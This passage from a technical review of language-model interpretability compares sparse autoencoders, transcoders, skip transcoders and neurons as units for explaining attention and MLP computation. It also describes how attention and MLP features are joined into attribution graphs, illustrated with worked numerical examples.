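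The supervised features would not have revealed the role of "and". The first name in the standard prompts is always the one before "and", so a feature built from the averages is the same whether it is described as representing the first name or the name before "and". An SAE can suggest attributes that nobody has thought of, while supervision works only for those the researcher already has in mind.

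### What better training changed

*SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, June 2024) reports a more careful search than the preprint's for SAEs that do well on the editing test. With improved training, gated SAEs came close to the supervised features while exchanging only two features, the same number as a supervised edit. TopK SAEs limited to three active features usually did better still, and SAEs with an L1 penalty did clearly worse.

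The 2025 version of the original paper therefore drops the negative verdict and concludes that some newer SAE designs, when trained on IOI text, can edit attributes about as well as supervised features. In the 2024 search, the researchers chose the sparsity penalty and training checkpoint by how close the edited activations came to the desired ones. For the TopK SAEs, they fixed the number of active features at three to match the three attributes they expected. Someone exploring an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know the desired activations or how many attributes to expect. The results show that SAEs can represent these attributes in a few usable features, but not that a general-purpose SAE does so.

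Edits could also work well without the SAE finding the researchers' own concepts. For the correct name, many SAE features pointed in directions similar to the supervised ones. The similarity was low for Pos, and Makelov and colleagues think this is because the SAEs split the attribute among several features. Edits performed worse when the researchers chose features by interpretation instead of by distance.

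An SAE can also miss an attribute that the model uses. Ablating either the correct name or the repeated name in the queries of name mover head 10.0 changed the logit difference by about 0.5. But the SAEs in the 2024 preprint had clear features for many of the correct names and few for the repeated ones. The vectors for the correct names were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, features for the repeated names began to appear. A feature's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

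### Beyond GPT-2 Small

Most of these findings concern GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 100 million parameters. The 2024 study also found the three feature families in one layer of Gemma-2B, but it tested head specialisation and the role of "and" only on GPT-2 Small.

Researchers have since studied attention-output SAEs in larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B in the work on dead features described earlier. That team found a clear pattern in most of the features it rated, so interpretable attention features also exist in a model many times larger. The team was testing a training method, however, and didn't use the features to explain particular heads.

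Other researchers have changed the method. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) treats heads individually and writes each head's input vectors as sums of input features, in order to describe attention features by rules. Kamath and colleagues studied attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku through features of the residual stream, and He, Wang and colleagues replaced attention layers with sparse units. Such work can show whether similar behaviours occur in newer models, but it doesn't directly test whether SAEs on attention outputs would find them there. A direct test could start by using the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to compare the top features of two induction heads in one layer of a Gemma 3 model, and then break long matches in ordinary text, as in the experiment on heads 5.1 and 5.5.

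## What do MLP-output features show about feed-forward computation?

An SAE trained on an MLP's output learns a set of directions that the MLP writes to the residual stream. If its feature for "a surname comes next" is active at a token, the MLP wrote in that feature's direction at that token. The feature doesn't show which parts of the MLP's input or which neurons contributed, because the SAE receives only the MLP's output.

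Knowing what an MLP outputs can be enough to answer a question about a later part of the model. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues studied attention heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They trained an SAE on the output of the first MLP and found features shared by numbers with the same last digit. These features describe information that the heads receive, but they don't show how the MLP computes a number's last digit.

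### Tracing an output feature back to neurons

The last step of an MLP is linear, so an output feature's activation divides exactly among neurons, much as an attention feature's activation divides among heads. With $a_n$ for the activation of neuron $n$, $o_n$ for its output vector and $w$ for the feature's encoder weights,

$$w \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n a_n\,(w \cdot o_n)$$

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE features tend to combine very many neurons, which makes MLP-output features hard to explain. A layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads but 3,072 neurons. To explain a feature, a researcher would have to explain why each of the neurons it combines was active.

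A made-up MLP with two neurons shows what the output alone leaves out. Neuron A responds to a title such as "Dr", neuron B responds to a first name, and both write the direction $u$, "a surname comes next". With $x_1$ for the title component of the input and $x_2$ for the first-name component,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \big[\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big]\, u$$

The MLP's input is (2, 0) at "Dr" and (0, 2) at "Maria". Its output is $2u$ at both tokens, so any SAE trained on the output must give them the same features. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, can have one feature for titles and another for first names, both with the decoder direction $u$.

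| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | MLP output along $u$ | SAE feature | Two transcoder features | One merged transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 2 |
| (2, −2) | 2 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 0 |

Training doesn't guarantee that the transcoder will separate the two causes. A single merged feature that responds to $x_1 + x_2$ gives the right output at "Dr" and "Maria" and uses only one dictionary entry. It fails on the third input, where the negative first-name component cancels the title, whereas the real neuron B would have stayed off. Training therefore favors separating two causes only if merging them would produce errors on the training text.

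### Connecting features through the weights

The transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues trained has the same form as a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. With $f(x)$ for the feature activations,

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_m f_m(x)$$

Its loss differs from the SAE's only in the target, which is the MLP's output instead of the vector that the encoder reads.

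This change makes it easy to connect features in different layers. Take feature $i$ in one layer's transcoder and feature $j$ in a later one, both active at the same token. Apart from a bias, the activation of $j$ is the dot product of its encoder weights $w_j$ with the residual stream. If the transcoder stands in for the earlier MLP, one of the vectors that make up the stream is $f_i\, d_i$, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. Its direct contribution to feature $j$ is therefore

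$$\text{edge}_{i \to j} = f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

If the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ contributes 1.5 on a text where its activation is 3 and 0.5 where its activation is 1. Only the activation depends on the text, so a researcher can compute the dot product from the weights alone and list the strongest possible connections without running the model.

In practice, the scale of the normalisation before the later MLP is a third factor. Dunefsky and colleagues measure it on each text and treat it as a constant for that text. The two features can have a large dot product even if they are never active together.

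The same step through an MLP with SAEs on both sides has no such fixed factor. Let $s$ be the activation of a feature before the MLP, $t$ the activation of a feature after it, and $a$ the activations of the neurons between them. A standard estimate of the first feature's contribution to the second is its activation times a gradient:

$$s\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial s} = s\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial s}$$

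The last term depends on which neurons are on. Suppose neuron A computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_3)$, where $x_3$ is a component for the end of a sentence. When $x_1 = 2$ and $x_3 = 0$, the neuron is on, the gradient is 1 and the title feature contributes 2. When $x_1 = 2$ and $x_3 = 3$, the neuron is off and the title feature contributes nothing, although its activation hasn't changed. The average contribution across the two texts is 1, which doesn't match the contribution in either text.

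A transcoder is also nonlinear, so a transcoder feature that copied neuron A would be off on the second text, and any edge leaving it would be zero. But the formula takes each feature's activation as given, so the nonlinearity is confined to which features are active, and the connections between them stay simple. These connections are in the transcoder, so they describe the MLP only to the extent that the transcoder approximates it.

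### Two studies of GPT-2 Small

Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what randomly chosen transcoder features respond to before reading any text that activates them, so that prior knowledge wouldn't bias their test of the method. They could look at activations, connections and token positions, but not at the tokens in the text. For first-layer features, they multiplied each feature's encoder weights by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to find the tokens that activate it most directly. One feature's top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", which suggests that it responds to Eastern European surnames.

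One of the chosen features was in the ninth layer, and at the token where it was active, the largest contributions came from first-layer features for semicolons. Attention heads also carried contributions from a year one token back, a surname two tokens back and an opening bracket six tokens back. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". They then read its top examples, which were semicolons in citations. Because they guessed before reading the examples, they could not have picked out connections to suit a known answer. They did only nine such studies, though, and say that more systematic tests would strengthen their case.

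Dunefsky and colleagues also examined a behaviour that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied in 2023. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small favours two-digit endings above 37, and the MLP in layer 10 (counting from zero) is responsible for much of this preference. They ran all 100 prompts of this form and ranked the layer's transcoder features by how much their activations varied. Each of the top three responds to years in a certain range and raises the scores of later years. This suggests a simple account of the computation, in which a few features cover overlapping ranges.

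The researchers then zeroed all but the top $k$ features, and did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because it raised the scores of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP. The 24th feature shows that a feature's activation can vary a lot without helping the prediction, so ranking by variance may have been a poor way to choose neurons as well.

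### Skip transcoders

When $k$ transcoder features are active, a small change to the input can move the output along at most $k$ directions, while an MLP's output can move along many more. Suppose an MLP returns half of its input at every token and also adds the vector $3u$ after a title. A transcoder would have to use features at every token to reproduce the halving, although a single matrix describes it completely.

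Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a learned matrix from input to output:

$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b$$

In the example, $W_{\text{skip}}$ would learn to halve its input, and the dictionary would need only the title feature. An SAE can't benefit from such a matrix because its target is its own input. The matrix could copy that input, leaving nothing for the features to reconstruct.

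The skip matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ produces part of the output without using any feature. Its effects can still be traced, because an earlier vector $y$ contributes $w_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\, y$ to a later feature and the matrix is the same for every text. But if the matrix produces most of the output, a list of active features describes only a small part of what the MLP did. Paulo and colleagues left a closer analysis of the matrix to future work.

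### Are transcoders better than SAEs on MLP outputs?

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the MLP's output with each reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss rose for a given number of active features. Transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. However, they chose the learning rate by testing transcoders and used it for the SAEs too, so better-tuned SAEs might have closed the gap.

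They also judged 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference that chance could easily produce. The SAE was applied to the MLP's input, so the result provides little evidence about MLP-output features.

Lieberum and colleagues got a less favourable result for transcoders on Gemma 2 in the same year. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the input. GPT-2 and Pythia have simpler neurons, so an advantage found in those models may not hold for Gemma 2.

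Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison with TopK dictionaries. To score interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B describe each feature from 40 examples and then use the description to judge new ones. In the fuzzing test, the model judged whether highlighted tokens activate the feature, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Dashes mark combinations without a result.

| Model and active features | Fuzzing: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Rise in loss: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
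|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders beat SAEs on both measures in every row. Plain transcoders had more interpretable features than SAEs but raised the loss more, which fits the mixed results of 2024. The plain transcoder did worse with 64 active features than with 32. More active features should help, so one of these runs may have trained badly.

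Part of the skip transcoder's lower loss comes from its extra matrix, which the fuzzing test doesn't cover. The results therefore show that the features are easier to describe and that the whole replacement is more accurate, but not that the features alone account for more of the output. Paulo and colleagues concluded that researchers should move from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders, preferably with a skip connection. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopted skip transcoders for the same reasons.

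For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues released transcoders for every layer, with and without the skip connection. The skip connection reduced unexplained variance at a given L0. On a test prompt with the 1B model, it also reduced the number of features needed to account for a given share of the influence on the prediction. These tests compare transcoders only with one another, so they don't help in choosing between a transcoder and an MLP-output SAE.

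### Do the neurons already suffice?

The study of subject-verb agreement by Arora and colleagues challenges the assumption in all these comparisons that neurons are poor units and need to be replaced with a learned dictionary. They found the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb should be "have" and not "has". For each of four sentence types, they selected units using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and tested the selection on 40 more pairs.

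Their main measure, faithfulness, has the same form as the share of the logit difference kept in the tests of "and". The researchers mean-ablated every unit outside the circuit and measured how much of the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms remained, counting the logit difference under mean ablation of all units as zero. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should destroy the behaviour if the circuit contains all the important units. The 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both tests.

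Integrated Gradients chooses neurons by averaging gradients over several steps between two versions of a sentence. With this method, circuits made of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits made of neurons. Switching to RelP, which freezes part of each activation function and needs only a single gradient, closed the gap. The switch improved SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly.

The SAE circuits also had an advantage because they could include an SAE's reconstruction error as a unit. This unit can carry a whole vector that no feature explains, so a small SAE circuit may be less interpretable than its size suggests. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, but Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require identifying a city's state and then that state's capital. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps and could change the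 answer by altering those neurons' activations.

The agreement experiments did not include transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) later made that comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Shabalin also co-wrote the 2025 paper that recommended transcoders, and the new results count partly against that recommendation.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that many transcoder features have nearly the same weights as a single neuron. To measure this in models with gated MLPs, they first had to decide which input direction a neuron responds to. A gated neuron computes

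$$a_n = g(p_n)\, q_n, \qquad p_n = w^{\text{gate}}_n \cdot x, \qquad q_n = w^{\text{up}}_n \cdot x$$

When $p_n$ is large and positive, $g(p_n)$ is close to $p_n$, so the activation is roughly $p_n q_n$ and its gradient is about $p_n w^{\text{up}}_n + q_n w^{\text{gate}}_n$. If $p_n$ and $q_n$ are similar in magnitude, the gradient points along $w^{\text{up}}_n + w^{\text{gate}}_n$ when $q_n$ is positive and along $w^{\text{up}}_n - w^{\text{gate}}_n$ when $q_n$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative activations.

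A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost never that similar. The table shows results for four Gemma Scope 2 transcoders. The first two columns of figures are for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column is an average over the second half of the layers, with a threshold of 0.7.

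| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Share of activations, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but are active far more often than the other features. Their share of activations rises steadily with model size in the single layer but not when averaged across layers, so the trend may not be general. Across all 13 public transcoders in the study, their average share in the second half of the layers ranged from 14 to 59 per cent. Neuron features were rare in the first layers of the models examined most closely.

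Some of these features affect the model's behaviour. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features for those neurons in public transcoders. Ablating the contributions of these features reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

### Do the other features reflect the MLP?

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately on ordinary text and still respond differently from the MLP when the input changes slightly. To check for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared their Jacobians, the matrices that give how fast each output number changes with each input number. Every active feature adds the matrix $d_i w_i^{\top}$ to the transcoder's Jacobian. The edge formula uses the same two vectors, so a mismatch between the Jacobians also casts doubt on the edges.

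In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, an equal number of the MLP's most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder. Neurons have an advantage in this test because they are parts of the MLP, so the more informative result is that the other features added almost nothing. The test covers only very small changes to the input, not the effect of removing a feature entirely.

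A second test asked whether training again from a different random start produces the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as stable if the second transcoder had one with similar encoder and decoder directions. These are the results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

| Transcoder | Stable features | Neuron features | Share of stable features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
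| TopK, 32K entries | 9,800 | 8,100 | 78% |
| TopK, 256K entries | 20,400 | 14,200 | 62% |
| TopK, 1M entries | 22,000 | 11,500 | 48% |
| JumpReLU, 262K entries | 67,000 | 13,000 | About 20% at most |

Shabalin and Piotrowski state in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. The table supports this for small TopK transcoders but much less for the JumpReLU transcoder, which has at least 50,000 stable features that do not match a neuron. They acknowledge these features but do not explain them. The difference matters because the public Gemma 3 transcoders use JumpReLU.

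Stability alone doesn't show that those features reflect the MLP's computation. Two transcoders trained on the same text could both learn a common pattern in it, even if the MLP has no separate unit for that pattern. The Jacobian results give this reading some support, since they come from JumpReLU transcoders and non-neuron features contributed little there.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried keeping only each MLP's most active neurons. This disturbed the model's predictions badly at first. After they trained a linear correction to the output, predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still higher. However, they trained the correction for accurate predictions as well as accurate reconstruction, which may explain part of the neurons' advantage in prediction.

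### What a learned dictionary adds

Transcoder features represented specific concepts better than neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and found the feature or neuron that best distinguished each pair from similar text. They then looked at the text that activated this unit most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the right pair for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and none of the neurons.

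This advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7 per cent for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once, 2.6 per cent for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6 per cent for neurons. Neurons did slightly better than transcoders on a broader set of 113 classification tasks, but a neuron can help to classify text by a concept without representing that concept.

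Neurons are also hard to interpret when they are only moderately active. In one test, a language model received ten example texts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a new text belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations. Even a compact circuit of 200 neurons may therefore be hard to explain if the relevant activations are weak.

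When a neuron has several roles, a learned feature can sometimes isolate one of them by combining neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also has other roles. The transcoder has features that mix two to four neurons and respond specifically to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate a neuron's meanings, but they are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such features.

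The same checks were run on two TopK SAEs with 262,144 features, trained on MLP outputs from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A neuron feature is one whose encoder and decoder both resemble a single neuron's output vector, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Neuron features made up 4.4 per cent of the dictionary and 19.2 per cent of activations. In the second SAE, 83.4 per cent of the neuron features reappeared, compared with 1.2 per cent of the other features.

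Fewer than one feature in twenty therefore reappeared when the random seed changed. This result is from a single layer and one SAE design, and the JumpReLU transcoder results suggest that other designs may be more stable. Even so, a researcher who finds a "surname comes next" feature in an MLP-output SAE should check whether a second SAE has it and whether a single neuron writes that direction. If one does, the neuron's input weights give a direct clue to the feature's cause that the SAE can't provide.

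## Can attention features and MLP features be joined into one circuit?

Most behaviours depend on attention and MLPs in several layers, so a dictionary for one output can show only one step. When a model predicts "she" after "Maria sings because", attention has to bring information about "Maria" to the last token, and an MLP may then turn it into a preference for "she". To follow both steps, researchers build a graph whose nodes are features from both kinds of layer and whose edges represent each feature's effect on later features. Recursive DFA can't do this alone because it stops at MLPs. Researchers have traced effects through MLPs either by estimating them with gradients or by replacing the MLPs with transcoders.

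### Estimating effects with gradients

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small research model with six layers. Replacing a vector with the sum of its SAE features, bias and reconstruction error doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it lets researchers alter each feature activation and each error separately. Each node in the resulting graph is one feature or one error at one token position.

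They measured the effect of a node with pairs of sentences. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node is the change in $m$ when the node takes the value $a'$ that it has in the second sentence, while the model reads the first:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m(a \leftarrow a') - m(a) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

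The exact value requires a separate run for every node. The gradient on the right gives an estimate for all nodes at once, but it can be wrong because the model is nonlinear. In Pythia-70M, it underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used Integrated Gradients with ten steps, which was slower but much more accurate for these nodes.

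The effect along an edge is the change in the upstream node, multiplied by the rate at which the downstream node responds to it and by the rate at which $m$ responds to the downstream node. For edges between one layer's residual stream and the next, part of that effect passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, so Marks and colleagues subtract that part to avoid counting it twice.

Which MLP features an attention feature can affect depends on the model's architecture. In Pythia, the attention and MLP in a layer read the same residual stream vector, so an attention feature can affect MLP features only in later layers. In GPT-2, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it, so an attention feature can also affect MLP features in the same layer.

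### How much of the behaviour the circuits cover

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on subject-verb agreement, using the same measure of faithfulness that Arora and colleagues later used. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. To test completeness, they ablated the circuit and left everything else in place. Ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

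Some of this advantage comes from how the comparison was set up. The "neurons" include coordinates of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues showed that these coordinates are much worse units than the neurons inside the MLP. The faithfulness scores also start at layer 2, because nodes in earlier layers often respond to particular words, and the test sentences didn't always contain the words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

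Error nodes also make the circuits look smaller, because each counts as one node but is a whole vector, which may contain many things the SAE failed to separate. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the faithfulness test without them. Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

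The scores of the SAEs point the same way:

| Vector replaced by its reconstruction | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

Lieberum and colleagues later found the same pattern in Gemma 2. The dictionaries explained similar shares of variance, but errors in the residual stream did more damage. This is a reason to build circuits from attention and MLP outputs and to leave out the residual stream dictionary where possible.

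A circuit small enough to read may cover little of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues studied sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". They raised the threshold for including a node until 86 nodes were left, and could then describe two routes. In the first, embedding and MLP features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the second, attention carries this information to the end of the relative clause, where features that detect the end of such clauses are active. The two routes have clearly different roles, but the 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

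Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. They found a circuit of 67 features, labelled each one and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. One of these was an attention feature that responds to female-related words in biographies of women. On balanced data, accuracy in predicting profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, while agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. The researchers could therefore use the labels to predict the effect of removing features. This is stronger evidence for the circuit's nodes than for its edges, because they removed features without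 checking how one had activated another.

### Making the graph linear

Ge and colleagues avoided estimating effects through MLPs. They combined SAEs on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small with a transcoder for each MLP. If attention patterns and normalisation scales stay fixed, each edge between active features is a constant times the activation of the source. With the notation of the earlier sections, the contribution of feature $i$ at position $s$ to attention feature $m$ at position $t$, and the contribution of $m$ to MLP feature $j$ at the same position, are

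$$\text{edge}_{i \to m} = f_i \sum_h A^h_{ts}\,\big(w_m \cdot W_O^h W_V^h\, d_i\big), \qquad \text{edge}_{m \to j} = f_m\,(d_m \cdot w_j)$$

The first expression is DFA applied to one source feature, and the second is the transcoder edge formula with an attention feature as its source. Each feature adds up its incoming contributions and applies a ReLU, which leaves the sum unchanged if the feature is active. Multiplying the edges along a chain of active features, from a token to an output score, therefore gives the chain's exact contribution to that score.

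Ge and colleagues describe this graph as strictly linear and free of approximations. This is true of how its edges are calculated, but the transcoders and attention SAEs reconstruct the MLP and attention outputs only approximately. The transcoders leave between 6 and 27 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, depending on the layer, and the attention SAEs leave between 8 and 31 per cent.

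Ge and colleagues traced a circuit for brackets that combines attention and MLP features. It includes a feature in the second attention layer that is active inside square brackets, and more strongly inside nested ones. On the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", this feature's activation comes mainly from a feature of the first MLP that identifies opening brackets, and another feature of that MLP, for closing brackets, suppresses it. On average, 83.8 per cent of the positive contribution passed through a single attention head. So the MLP identifies the brackets, and attention adds and subtracts these signals at later tokens. At "3", after the inner bracket has closed, the opening brackets contribute 314 per cent of the feature's final activation, and the closing bracket cancels most of the excess.

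### Hierarchical attribution

A graph for a full prompt can have thousands of active features, so Ge and colleagues needed an automatic way to reduce it. They score node $v$ by its activation times the gradient of the target's activation:

$$\text{attr}(v) = a_v\,\frac{\partial a_{\text{target}}}{\partial a_v}$$

Standard attribution calculates all the scores before deleting low-scoring nodes, which can leave some nodes with no path to the target. Suppose features B and D contribute 1.0 and −0.9 to feature C, and C passes its activation of 0.1 to the target unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, standard attribution deletes C but keeps B, which has a score of 1.0 but affects the target only through C.

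Hierarchical attribution deletes nodes during the backward calculation:

1. Run the model with the transcoders in place and record all activations and attention patterns.
2. Delete the error nodes, because nobody can interpret them.
3. Start at the target and move backwards, computing the score of a node only after all the nodes it feeds.
4. If a score is below the threshold, set that node's gradient to zero, so that earlier nodes get no credit through it.
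5. Keep the nodes that still have a gradient.

In the example, step 4 cuts off C, and B then scores zero. Across 20 IOI prompts and 30 thresholds, this method consistently preserved more of the output score than standard attribution did with the same number of nodes.

Ge and colleagues also prove that, in the linear graph, the target's activation equals the sum of the scores of all leaf nodes, which are nodes with no incoming edges, such as token embeddings and errors. After pruning, they can add up the scores of the remaining leaves to see how much of the target's activation the circuit explains, without running the model again. They consider this an advantage because later layers can't compensate for a deletion, as they may when a researcher ablates part of a running model. But for the same reason, the sum doesn't predict what the model would do if a researcher removed the pruned features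 from it. The calculation also assumes that every feature left in the circuit stays active.

As Ge and colleagues write step 4, the threshold is positive and applies to the signed score, so it deletes every node with a negative effect on the target. The pruned graph can therefore show only what supported a prediction, and its leaves may add up to more than the original output. Marks and colleagues instead select nodes by the absolute size of their effects, so features with large negative effects stay in the circuit.

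### A worked example with error nodes

The following made-up graph ignores biases and covers the text "Maria sings because", where the model's score for "she" is 4.0. An attention feature for "a woman's name came earlier" has an activation of 2.0 at "because", and an MLP feature for "a pronoun for a woman comes next" has an activation of 2.5. Each unit of the MLP feature's activation adds 1.2 to the score for "she".

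| From | To | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Token "Maria" | Attention feature | 2.0 |
| Attention feature | MLP feature | 2.0 |
| Attention error | MLP feature | 0.5 |
| Attention feature | Score of "she" | 0.6 |
| MLP feature | Score of "she" | 3.0 |
| MLP error | Score of "she" | 0.4 |

Two routes lead from "Maria" to "she" through features alone. The direct route from the attention feature contributes 0.6, and the route through the MLP feature contributes 2.0 × 1.2 = 2.4. Together they account for 3.0 of the total 4.0, or 75 per cent. The attention error contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 through the MLP feature, and the MLP error contributes 0.4. These two errors make up the remaining 25 per cent.

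If we count only the last step, features supply 3.6 of the 4.0 that reaches "she" directly, or 90 per cent. This share is higher than when earlier steps are included because it leaves out the error that produced a fifth of the MLP feature's own activation.

Researchers report both kinds of share. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the tokens through features only, which is 75 per cent here. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from sources other than errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. In the example, this share is 90 per cent for the output, 80 per cent for the MLP feature and 100 per cent for the attention feature. With weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.75, the average is 90 per cent. Both scores use the absolute sizes of contributions, so they match the signed sums in this example only because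 no contribution is negative.

Neither score shows what would happen if the model ran on the features alone, without the error terms. Suppose the MLP feature has a threshold of 2.2. Without the attention error, its input falls from 2.5 to 2.0 and it switches off. The score of "she" then drops to 0.6, which is 15 per cent of the original rather than the 75 per cent estimated from the graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish reconstruction from replacement. To test replacement, they run the whole model with the substitutes in place and compare its predictions with the original's. They argue that this matters because a replacement should explain the behaviour on its own and respond to changes as the original does.

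The graph also allows two ways of measuring how much each part contributed to "she". The MLP wrote 3.4 of the 4.0 directly, including its error, and attention wrote 0.6. But without the attention feature, the score would fall by 3.0 even if the MLP feature stayed active. The 3.4 and the 3.0 can't be added, because the MLP uses attention's output and most of the score therefore depends on both. It is more accurate to say that, on this prompt, attention carried the information about "Maria" to "because" and the MLP turned most of it into a prediction.

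### Attention features with cross-layer transcoders

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* method replaces a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph when several successive MLPs strengthen the same feature. The method has no attention features. It uses the original attention heads with their patterns fixed, so attention appears only in the graph's edges.

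As a result, an edge between features at two different tokens combines every route through attention. Let $\mathcal{A}_\ell$ be the linear operation that layer $\ell$'s attention performs across positions when its patterns are fixed. If a source feature writes $d_i$ at position $s$ and layers $a$ to $b$ lie between it and the target, the edge is

$$f_i\; w_j \cdot \Big[(1 + \mathcal{A}_b) \cdots (1 + \mathcal{A}_{a+1})(1 + \mathcal{A}_a)\Big]_{ts}\, d_i$$

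Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each selection of layers, where choosing 1 means the vector passes that layer unchanged. With three layers of 12 heads, 36 routes use a single head. If the target is four tokens after the source, another 2,160 routes use two heads, because the information can stop at any of five positions on the way. The edge is a single number that sums the effects of all these routes. A CLT feature also writes a separate vector at each later layer, and the sum includes those effects too.

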